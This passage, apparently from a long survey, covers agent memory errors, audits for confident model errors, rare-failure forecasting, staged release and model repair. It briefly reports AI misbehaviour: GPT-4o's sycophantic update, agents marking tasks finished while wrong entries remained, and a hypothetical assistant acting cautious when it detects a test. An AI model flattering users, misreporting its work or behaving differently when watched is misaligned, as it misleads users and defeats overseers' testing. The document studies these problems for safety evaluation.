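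If someone deletes the lesson about reordering the steps, the agent still has records of customers it served while following that lesson. Those records contain rearranged certificate payments, so the agent may write the same advice again the next time it summarises them. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

For evidence, they traced where lessons came from. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. They counted a lesson as a descendant of an earlier one if it came from the record of a task in which the agent had the earlier lesson in its context. In most of the six settings, descendants of flagged lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points.

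This pattern fits error reproduction, but hard tasks could also produce it. If an agent retrieves a lesson mainly for hard tasks, the lesson will probably be flagged, and its descendants will come from the same hard tasks. Wang and colleagues did not adjust for task difficulty or report the group sizes.

Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, followed individual claims through one such agent's run. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen, and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot that was empty. After an observation that contradicted both claims, the agent corrected its location but not the contents of the pot. The claim about the pot stayed in the summary through several more rewrites, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. It then became ambiguous and disappeared,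 without the agent ever explicitly correcting it. The recorded location later became wrong again.

The researchers chose this run afterwards, so it shows that wrong claims can survive rewriting, but not how often they do. If each rewrite had a 10% chance of removing a wrong claim, the claim would still survive ten rewrites about 35% of the time. Rewriting more often would not solve the problem by itself, because rewriting can also remove true facts.

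### Stores that clean themselves

False records do not always come to dominate an agent's store. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers each question by reading a few randomly chosen records from its store, adds its answer as a new record, and never deletes any. In 220 runs that started with 90% of the records false, the store ended with almost no false records in 39 and mostly false records in 173. Only 8 ended in between, so an average over all the runs would describe very few of them.

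Which way a store goes depends on how readily the model copies false records. This is easiest to see when they are rare. Suppose a small share f of the store is false and the agent reads k records each time. The chance that one of them is false is about k·f. If the agent then copies the falsehood with probability c, about k·c·f of its new records are false. The false share grows if this is greater than f, which means that

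c > 1/k

If an agent reads five records per question and copies 10% of the falsehoods it reads, false records are half as common among the records it adds as in the existing store, so the store gradually gets cleaner. If it copies 30%, they are one and a half times as common, and the store gets worse. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold of 1/k, where k is the number of records read per question, which gives 20% here. In tests with 36 real facts, the threshold correctly predicted the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs.

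A model's own knowledge partly protects it from copying false records. When every record it read was false, the model copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts where its knowledge was weakest, and 41% of the time where it was strongest. Even with a capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the store ended up mostly false in all 20 runs.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding a limited number of verified records early worked better than adding the same number late. A rule that admitted only consistent answers backfired, because most existing records were false and the rule favoured the majority. The share of false records then reached about 99% with every model.

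These results come from mostly artificial facts and random retrieval. Real systems usually search for the most relevant records, and when Chen and colleagues retrieved records that way, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often real stores correct themselves.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
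|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | An answer about every new lesson | The reviewer overlooks an error |
| Review by other models | Several attempts, and models that make different mistakes | The models share a misconception |
| Attempts to falsify the lesson | An automatic check and suitable test cases | The lesson fails only in cases nobody tested |
| Narrower scope | Evidence of where the lesson fails | The lesson is wrong everywhere |
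| Expiry | A time limit, or failures that the agent can detect | The agent learns the same error again from old records |
| Deletion with derived entries | A log of which lessons influenced which records | Some influences are missing from the log |

An agent can check its conclusions by asking a person. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, an agent that learns tasks from instructions in ordinary English. In a sample dialogue, the instructor tells it to push a button to turn on the light. The agent infers that pushing the button causes the light to come on, and asks the instructor whether this is right.

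Confirming rules in this way takes one question for each rule the agent infers. Earlier systems such as LEAP and DISCIPLE asked the instructor to approve or change every step of their reasoning, which would mean 2,000 questions for 100 tasks of 20 steps each. If the agent inferred 30 rules during those tasks, confirming each rule once would take 30 questions.

Instructo-Soar also asked for help when it did not know how to continue, and it got stuck less often as it learned. But an agent that asks only when it is stuck may, like the delivery robot, never ask about a wrong rule. The best time to check such a rule is when the agent first infers it. Zhu and colleagues' system proposes up to three lessons per task, so a person checking them all would have to review up to 300 lessons per 100 tasks. This workload is one reason to use other models as reviewers.

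Tang and colleagues go further and test a lesson by trying to make it fail. Their system first turns each lesson into a hypothesis that specifies when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check that result. It then applies the lesson temporarily and stores it only if it meets three conditions:

- The average gain on tasks where the lesson should help is at least η.
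- The failure rate on cases chosen to expose its weaknesses is at most δ.
- The average damage on tasks the agent could already do is at most β.

The designers choose these three limits. If a lesson is useful but fails mostly in one kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's scope once and retests it. For example, "never pay with a travel certificate" could become "do not use a travel certificate to pay for a change to a booking". Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the lessons their system stored were harmful.

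The main burden is testing. To be 95% confident that a lesson fails in fewer than 5% of look-alike cases, an agent would have to test it on 59 randomly chosen ones without a failure. It also needs a reliable way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. For the certificate lesson, it can use a booking system that rejects invalid payments, but a hotel search gives no sign that the traveller meant another San José.

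Tang and colleagues' system keeps monitoring lessons after storing them, and stops retrieving those that fail too often. This works only if the agent notices the failures. Expiry after a fixed time would not require this, but it would also remove lessons that are still correct. Wang and colleagues' temporary guidance goes furthest, expiring after one task. It did not make their agents slower on average, and these agents needed fewer model calls than those with stored lessons. However, they kept their raw records, so an error could still return from there.

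To delete a lesson and everything derived from it, an agent needs a log of which lessons were in its context during each task and which records it used to write each new lesson. This log can flag far too many lessons. If the agent retrieved a bad lesson in 20 tasks and wrote two new lessons from each, the log would flag all 40, although many might be correct. Rechecking them would preserve more useful knowledge than deleting them all, but would take more work. Dependency records within a single task have the same problem on a smaller scale.

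### Correcting the history but not the world

Removing an error from an agent's memory does not undo its effects elsewhere. If an agent books the wrong hotel and someone later edits its history to show the right one, the traveller is still booked at the wrong hotel.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents continue after an error. In their first experiment, agents filled in a plan, such as a weekly schedule, by looking up the correct entries. The researchers saved 319 points at which an agent had made a wrong entry. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from each point with different versions of the history, and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, ended up correct.

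| History the new agent received | Entries that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With an added note that contained no useful information | 51% |
| With an added note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value | 66% |
| Edited to show that the first agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions contained the same correct value. Most of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not have an explanation for this. The edited history made the work look finished, but that would only lead one to expect the new agent to skip the entry with that value. The helpful note also came as a message from the user, whereas the false correction appeared as the agent's own action, so part of the difference could come from how much the agent trusted each source.

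Their second experiment used tasks with everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept the change or undid it, and separately set the outcome recorded in the agent's history to success or failure. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
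| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

An accurate history was better in both cases. Claude Sonnet 5 added an entry again in 51% of runs when the history wrongly reported that adding it had failed, compared with 4% when the history correctly reported success. For six of eight models, the benefit of a success report depended on the database's state in a similar way, by the study's main statistical standard.

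Agents also create such mismatches without anyone editing their history. In the data behind the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of these (about 37%) the plan still contained a wrong entry that was marked as successfully set in the agent's history. In the second experiment, by contrast, all 72 changes marked as successful in the history were present in the database before the researchers intervened.

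## Finding confident errors in a deployed model

Pakhomov and colleagues could count the wrong entries in their agents' finished plans because they knew the right ones. Nobody has a full set of right answers for a model in public use, and when the model is confidently wrong, people have no reason to look for the right answer. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, which is similar to the delivery robot's. A person checks a photograph only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat.

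Complaints from users fill only part of this gap, because users report only the failures they notice. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), point out that a bank eventually hears about a fraud it missed, because the customer sees the charge. If a filter passes a page of hate speech as harmless and an advert appears beside it, the firm that runs the filter usually never finds out. A traveller will complain about a hotel in the wrong country, but probably not about one that cost more than it needed to.

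### How many random checks it takes

The simplest remedy is a random audit. Suppose a share p of all uses falls in a failure region, meaning a set of cases that the model gets wrong. If an auditor checks n uses chosen at random, the chance that none of them is a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. To get this chance down to δ, the auditor needs about

n = ln(1/δ) / p

checks. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 checks to find with 95% probability, and one that occurs once in a million takes about 3 million. The rarer failure still matters, because in 100 million uses we should expect 100 of them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to language models and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by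 a factor of ten in expected failures.

The formula also implies that if n random checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a test of 2,800 runs in which a model never showed one kind of misbehaviour. That result is compatible with a rate of about 0.1%, or some 100,000 failures in 100 million similar uses.

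Random checks are especially inefficient when the cases that matter are rare. In an example from Attenberg and colleagues, fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of both hate speech and other pages. About one page in 20,000 is hate speech that the classifier missed, so someone would have to check about 60,000 random pages to have a 95% chance of finding one.

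These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure they see. If the auditor spots only a share r of failures, the number of checks rises to ln(1/δ)/(rp), so an auditor who spots one in ten needs ten times as many. If the auditor makes the same wrong generalisation as the model, r is zero and no number of checks is enough.

### Asking about one case or the whole rule

Checking individual cases is slow partly because each answer provides little information. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared several kinds of question a learner can ask a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks about one chosen case. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or provides a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong.

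Suppose exactly one four-digit code opens a lock. With membership queries, the learner tries one code at a time, and each "no" eliminates only that code. In the worst case this takes 9,999 queries, whatever order the learner chooses. With a single equivalence query, the learner can propose the rule "no code opens this lock". The only counterexample is the right code, so the teacher has to reveal it.

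This works only if the learner may propose that no code opens the lock. If each proposal has to name one code as correct, the teacher can answer every wrong guess by saying that code doesn't work, and the learner may again need as many as 9,999 queries.

A developer would like to ask an equivalence query about a deployed model's whole behaviour, but Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer such questions reliably. She showed that random tests can stand in for them. For the i-th rule that the learner proposes, the number of tests is

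(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

where ε is the share of cases on which an accepted rule may be wrong, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The number grows with i because each new rule is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, the first rule needs about 3,700 tests and the tenth about 9,900.

Random tests cannot fully replace the teacher, though. The hypothesis "no code opens this lock" is wrong about only one code in 10,000, so it would pass 3,700 random tests about 69% of the time. Finding such rare exceptions requires a better source of counterexamples.

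### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers online and offered them up to 50 cents for each web page they found that a classifier got wrong. In the first design, workers had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. In this second version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to submit but were not the errors the researchers wanted. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was mistaken. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error and paid larger bonuses for errors the classifier had made with more confidence. Other people judged whether each submission was an error.

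They compared this with a standard check that samples pages evenly across the classifier's levels of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, against 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors the workers found. The errors seemed to form coherent groups, which suggests that the workers had found whole types of page that the classifier missed.

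The comparison makes the workers look somewhat better than they were, because they could see how the classifier had labelled a page before deciding whether to submit it. The 27% is therefore a share of the pages they submitted, not of all the pages they looked at. It also can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, since people submit whatever they happen to think of.

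People may find counterexamples more easily if they know what rule they are trying to break. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) proposes deriving readable rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, then asking workers to find cases that contradict the rules. This resembles an equivalence query, but a worker's failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes the method's extension to photographs in a 2020 public challenge, which gave participants incentives to find images that current classifiers got wrong.

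### Searching where errors cluster

A program can also direct the search, leaving people only to provide the right answers. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained only on photographs of black dogs and white or brown cats. It may learn to tell the animals apart by colour and then confidently call a white dog a cat.

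Their method first sorts the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats each group as an option in a bandit problem, where the reward is finding an error. At each step, an optimistic algorithm picks a group, and a person gives the true label of a random case from it. Each error found leaves fewer in that group, which the algorithm has to account for.

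Suppose a model has confidently labelled 10,000 photographs as cats, but 300 of them are white dogs. A person who checks 2,000 at random will find about 60 dogs. If the dogs are all in one group of 400 photographs, the algorithm needs only a few checks to detect the group's high error rate. It could find all 300 with perhaps 500 checks in total.

In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, Lakkaraju and colleagues' method did better than checking predictions at random or checking the least certain ones. However, they counted any prediction above 65% as confident and let the method check 20% of these cases. A developer could not check anywhere near 20% of 100 million uses. The method also assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm can do better than blind search.

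The same test included two methods that looked for unfamiliar inputs by choosing the photographs furthest from the training data. Both did worse than the guided search, even though only they had access to the training data. This may be because a model can make errors on new combinations of familiar features. The white dog, for example, has the shape of the black dogs and the colour of the white cats. An unfamiliarity detector can also waste checks on strange photographs that the model classifies correctly. This is only one comparison on one set of images, but the CoinRun detectors had a similar weakness when a coin appeared in an unusual place.

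### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a model fail, for example by rewriting a prompt until the model gives dangerous instructions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that using optimisation to search for failures can find ones too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it searches the wrong kinds of input or stops too early. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful attack also doesn't show how often the failure will occur.

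Jones and colleagues try to predict what will happen at a larger scale from a test in which nothing has gone wrong. A language model generates words partly at random, so a prompt that it answers safely once may produce a harmful answer on another attempt. For each test prompt, they measure the probability of the harmful answer, even if it is far too small to show up in a few samples. They can calculate this directly for a specific answer, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

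Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. If p is the probability expected for the worst of n prompts, then empirically −log p tends to follow a power law in n. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has halved −log p, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻² and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. The method fits this trend to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

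Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Forecasts from a simpler statistical model were too low 72% of the time.

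They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

These forecasts covered an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from their failures and users who find new uses for the model will break this assumption.

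### Making a rare failure common enough to count

Several methods from 2026 estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt without waiting for it to fail. Reichherzer and colleagues take a model before and after safety training and exaggerate the difference between the two in the unsafe direction. In the simplest case, the model chooses between a safe and an unsafe word, and training has reduced the chance of the unsafe one from 1% to 0.1%, which divides the odds by about ten. Multiplying the original odds by ten raises the chance from 1% to about 9%, and doing so again raises it to about 51%. They measure the failure rate at these exaggerated settings, where failures are common, work out how fast it changes, and extrapolate back to the real models.

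In one test, a model had to write code that compared two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison took. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contained no failures. When the difference between the two versions of the model was exaggerated, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. Of 41 estimated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, down to rates of about one in 100,000. The two worst estimates for whole functions were about eight times too low and five times too high. The method requires access to both versions of the model and was tested only on short pieces of code from one small model, Qwen3-8B.

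Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, then correct the estimate with importance weighting, which active learners also use to correct their samples. In their most easily verified tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the training it requires. These tests used models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The estimate can also be far too low if the altered model rarely produces some form of the failure.

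In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. While it writes many answers at once, they use its internal representations to judge which unfinished answers are more likely to end in failure, and shift effort towards those. This guidance will presumably help little if the representations contain no sign of the coming failure.

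Developers also need to know how far to trust such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and that remains usable when a method wrongly estimates the probability as exactly zero.

None of these methods can measure a failure nobody has thought of, because someone first has to define what counts as a failure. They would help a developer who suspects that a model sometimes leaks secrets, but not one who doesn't suspect that the model misreads wet floors.

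### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the damage from undiscovered errors by releasing a model to a few users first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. How well this works depends on whether anyone notices the failures, which could be as rare as one in a million uses.

| Uses in the stage | Expected failures | Chance of noticing any, if every failure is obvious | Chance of noticing any, if users notice 1 in 50 |
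|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically 100% | 86% |

If the failures are obvious, the developer will almost certainly learn of the problem by the third stage, after about 11 failures at most. If users notice only one failure in 50, the model will probably reach the last stage before anyone discovers the error. Random audits would not help much in the early stages, because a 95% chance of finding the error requires 3 million checks and the first two stages together contain only 1.1 million uses. If any of the failures could be catastrophic, the outcome again depends on whether an audit finds the error before a catastrophic failure occurs.

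A small release provides realistic prompts for forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring the highest probability of a harmful answer after release and use the trend to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This could give a warning before the first failure, but only for the kinds of failure the developer already measures. Early users may also differ from later ones, and the way people use a model changes over time.

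### When the model changes after the test

Audits and forecasts describe the model that the developer tested. Most current language models have fixed weights until the next version, so this is also the model that people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model kept learning from its users.

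Its example is a coding assistant that updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, the assistant refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to refusals, often for legitimate reasons such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns to please its users, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to behave more cautiously when a request looks like a test. A confident error could grow stronger in the same way, since each wrong suggestion that a user accepts would reinforce the error.

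Testing the model repeatedly takes a lot of work. If the model changed every day and each version needed its own 3,000 checks, the auditor would have to make over a million checks a year. The model might also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

In its post, the Initiative also suggests that developers could keep logs of what the model learned, separate the parts that keep it safe from the parts that learn, or retest it automatically once it differs too much from the version they tested. Automatic retesting needs a measure of change that is sensitive to rare cases. If an update changes the model's behaviour in only 0.1% of cases, a comparison on 1,000 random cases will miss the change about 37% of the time. Monitoring the internal mechanisms behind a safe behaviour might catch such changes earlier, but the Initiative acknowledges that the tools for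 this do not yet exist.

The post also says that learning of this kind is not yet used at scale in the most capable models. It distinguishes changes to a model's weights from stored memories, which developers can simply delete. But agents that write notes to themselves already raise a similar problem, since developers who test such an agent with an empty memory may learn little about how it will behave after six months of taking notes.

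## Repairing a deployed model once an error is known

Suppose an audit finds that the delivery robot treats wet, shiny floors as safe. Its developer can easily stop it from crossing the one floor in the audit report, but it is harder to correct the underlying rule so that the robot also avoids wet tiles and wet ramps while still crossing dry ones. To find out which of these a repair has achieved, the developer has to test the robot on surfaces that weren't used in the repair, including dry ones it should still cross.

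| Repair | What the developer changes | Where the error can survive | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | All the weights, back to a saved copy | Wherever the earlier version had it too | The model loses other improvements |
| Retrain from scratch | All the weights, from new random values | Wherever the new data still fit the wrong rule | The new model makes new errors |
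| Fine-tune on corrected cases | Many or all of the weights, by further training | In situations unlike the corrected cases | Other skills get worse |
| Edit specific weights | A small part of the network | In consequences of the corrected fact | Related facts change too |
| Unlearn | The weights that produce unwanted knowledge | In other ways of asking for it | Related knowledge disappears |
| Add rules or filters | Nothing inside the model | In cases the rule does not recognise | The rule blocks harmless cases |

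### Going back to an earlier version

A developer that has kept an earlier version without the error can restore it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, that is, more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

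The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

Several kinds of test missed the fault. The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

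The user trial was a poor check for this fault because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. If a model has learned to please its raters, high ratings are weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, about three days after completing the release, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

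OpenAI could switch users back to the previous version of GPT-4o because each update had produced a separate model. GPT-4o does not learn continuously from its users. OpenAI had released five major updates in the model's first year, each with its own post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Switching back also removed any benefits of the latest update, which was meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data.

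The speed of the reversal also depended on how visible the fault was. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a developer may release several more updates before anyone notices it, and every saved version from that period will contain it.

### When every earlier version has the fault

Restoring an earlier version of a model removes only what the update added. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, not as free of sycophancy. Going back would not correct the delivery robot's belief that shiny floors are safe, because the robot has held it since its first week and every saved copy has it too.

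Retraining from scratch can remove a wrong generalisation, and starting with fresh weights avoids the loss of plasticity that long training can cause. But the new training data have to include cases where the right and wrong rules lead to different behaviour, as CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins did.

Cost is the main obstacle to retraining a large language model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes retraining one to correct a single fact as prohibitively expensive. The retrained model may also behave differently from the old one on any input, so its developer has to repeat every test, including those the old model passed. Repeating only the post-training is cheaper, but a fault that the model already had before post-training may come back.

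### Rules around the model

OpenAI's change to the system prompt did not alter the weights, so it took effect before the old model was restored. Rules that leave the weights unchanged are quick to add and easy to withdraw, but they are crude if the developer cannot describe the dangerous cases precisely. If 1% of shiny floors are wet, a rule that stops the delivery robot at every shiny floor would prevent all its falls on wet ones, but would also block 99 safe crossings for each dangerous one. A narrower rule needs something like a moisture sensor, because the robot's own encoding does not distinguish wet floors from dry shiny ones.

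When the error is factual, the software around a language model can look up the right answer and put it in the prompt. This works well if the lookup finds the right facts. In a test in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), Qwen3 received the correct new facts with each question and answered 96.6% of unfamiliar reasoning questions correctly on one dataset and 91.2% on another.

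Recognising which questions need the correction is difficult. GRACE stores corrections beside the model and applies one when a question's internal representation is close enough to a stored one. In a comparison on the older model GPT-J, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of zero for GRACE, whose stored corrections rarely took effect on paraphrases. WISE, which decides for each question whether to use a separate memory, succeeded 66.67% of the time, although the editing software's own check had reported that 141 of 147 corrections (96%) had worked. A developer who relied on this check would have overestimated the repair. WISE did much better on a newer model, so the gap between the two figures is not a fixed property of the method.

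### Correcting a single fact in the weights

Model editing changes a small part of the network to replace a fact. Researchers usually test it with false facts, so that the new answer can only come from the edit. One widely used test changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

An influential method called ROME treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. When the model has read her name, it produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the matrix turns this into a value Wk that later layers use. The editor first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "English". In the simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan give, it then replaces W with

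W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying this new matrix by k gives v*, as intended. For any other key k′, the output shifts by (v* − Wk) · (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk). The edit therefore leaves the output unchanged for keys at right angles to k, but changes it a lot for keys that resemble k.

The key comes from the end of the name, and the model processes text from left to right, so later words cannot change the key. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" produce the same key, and the edit supplies the same new value for both. Later layers receive the word "not" and could respond to it, but the edit included no example of when to withhold "English".

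Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on negated questions. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the published tests of AlphaEdit, a later method designed to leave other facts unchanged. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, examined MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. *SUIT* (2025) reports results on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. The questions below apply each kind of test to Darrieux, but the percentages are for whole test sets.

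| What the test checks | Example | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" | AlphaEdit | Prefers the new answer in 99% of cases |
| Paraphrase | "Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking" | AlphaEdit | Prefers the new answer in 93% |
| Negation | "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" | AlphaEdit | Still gives the new answer in 73% |
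| Another fact about her | "Danielle Darrieux was born in" | MEMIT | Prefers "English" to the right answer in 73% |
| Similar facts about others | "The mother language of [another French actor] is" | AlphaEdit | Passes 69%, down from 89% before editing |
| Logical consequence | "Was French her first language?" | AlphaEdit | Correct in 21% |

Every row except the last comes from Llama models with about 8 billion parameters. The edit is very good at producing the new answer and fairly good with paraphrases, but in many cases the model seems to have learned something closer to "say English after Darrieux" than to the new fact.

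Results on negation vary between datasets. On another set of facts, models edited with the nine methods gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions. Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B completed the original sentence with the new answer 93.4% of the time, but labelled the full statement true only 37.3% of the time.

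### Better results in conversation

These tests may underestimate what an edited model can do with a new fact. Most check whether a model continues an incomplete sentence with the right words. Ye and colleagues instead asked the model two-step questions as an ordinary user would, such as which country Darrieux's mother tongue comes from. A second language model scored the answers for agreement with the new fact, and its scores closely matched human judges' scores.

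Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 before editing and 65.8 after editing with ROME. Most answers received either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). In 81.3% of its correct answers, the model first stated the new fact and then reasoned from it. The model could work out many consequences of the new fact, so the edit did not have to change each one. With MEMIT, scores rose from 47 to 60 across four increasingly capable models, so future models may use edited facts even better.

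This does not prevent side effects. The same ROME edit made Qwen3.5-9B prefer the new answer in 67% of questions on other facts about the same person. Ye and colleagues measured this with incomplete sentences, so the rate in conversation is unclear.

Realistic tests can also make editing look worse. In many standard evaluations, a model sees the earlier words of the correct answer while it predicts the next one, so its early mistakes don't carry over into later words. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares this with letting the model write the whole answer itself. ROME's success rate on one question set fell from 96% to 74%, and that of another method, MEND, fell from 97% to 29%.

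### What breaks as edits accumulate

A deployed model may need thousands of corrections, and ROME and MEMIT do not directly limit the damage each correction does to other facts. AlphaEdit takes a sample of the keys to protect, finds the directions at right angles to all of them (the null space), and restricts each edit to those directions. By the formula above, the protected keys should keep their old values.

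In Suresh and Hariharan's replication, AlphaEdit worked up to about 3,000 edits, but performance declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit confines its edits to a null space, which is limited and computed only once, from a fixed sample. Large numbers of edits also reduced some models' general ability and their tendency to refuse harmful requests, neither of which the original evaluation had tested in this way. A developer who corrects thousands of facts could therefore also weaken an unrelated safety behaviour.

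The choice of sample also matters. According to *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's mathematics and programming scores to near zero with a sample of Wikipedia text, but left them near their original level with a different sample. Two other models were stable with either sample.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made many edits to Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time. They tested the model only after the last edit, and it had to write its own answers.

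| Method | Edited questions correct | Paraphrases correct | Unrelated answers preserved | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| MEMIT | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| WISE | 19% | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit | 60% | 51% | 21% | 8% |
| GLIME | 83% | 80% | 38% | 18% |

GLIME is Jung and colleagues' own method. It repeats some earlier edits during each new one, steers new changes away from the directions that earlier edits used, and trains the model on general examples of good and bad answers. It did best in every column, but preserved only 38% of unrelated answers.

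A correction that applies narrowly does little damage to unrelated facts but misses many of the cases it should cover. The method in *ALOE* (2026) kept at least 98% of unrelated answers unchanged in all nine combinations of model and dataset, after up to 1,301 edits. But the edited models gave the new answer to only 22% to 47% of paraphrases.

### Why corrected examples leave the rule open

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on corrected examples, has the same basic problem as editing. Ye and colleagues explain it with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly a model q fits a target distribution p:

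KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts x. If a prompt never occurs in the corrections, texts that begin with it have p = 0 and add nothing to the sum, whatever the model would write. Many different models can therefore fit the corrections perfectly and still respond differently to every other prompt. Which of them the training produces depends on its inductive bias, as with the two sets of weights that fitted Alice's flights.

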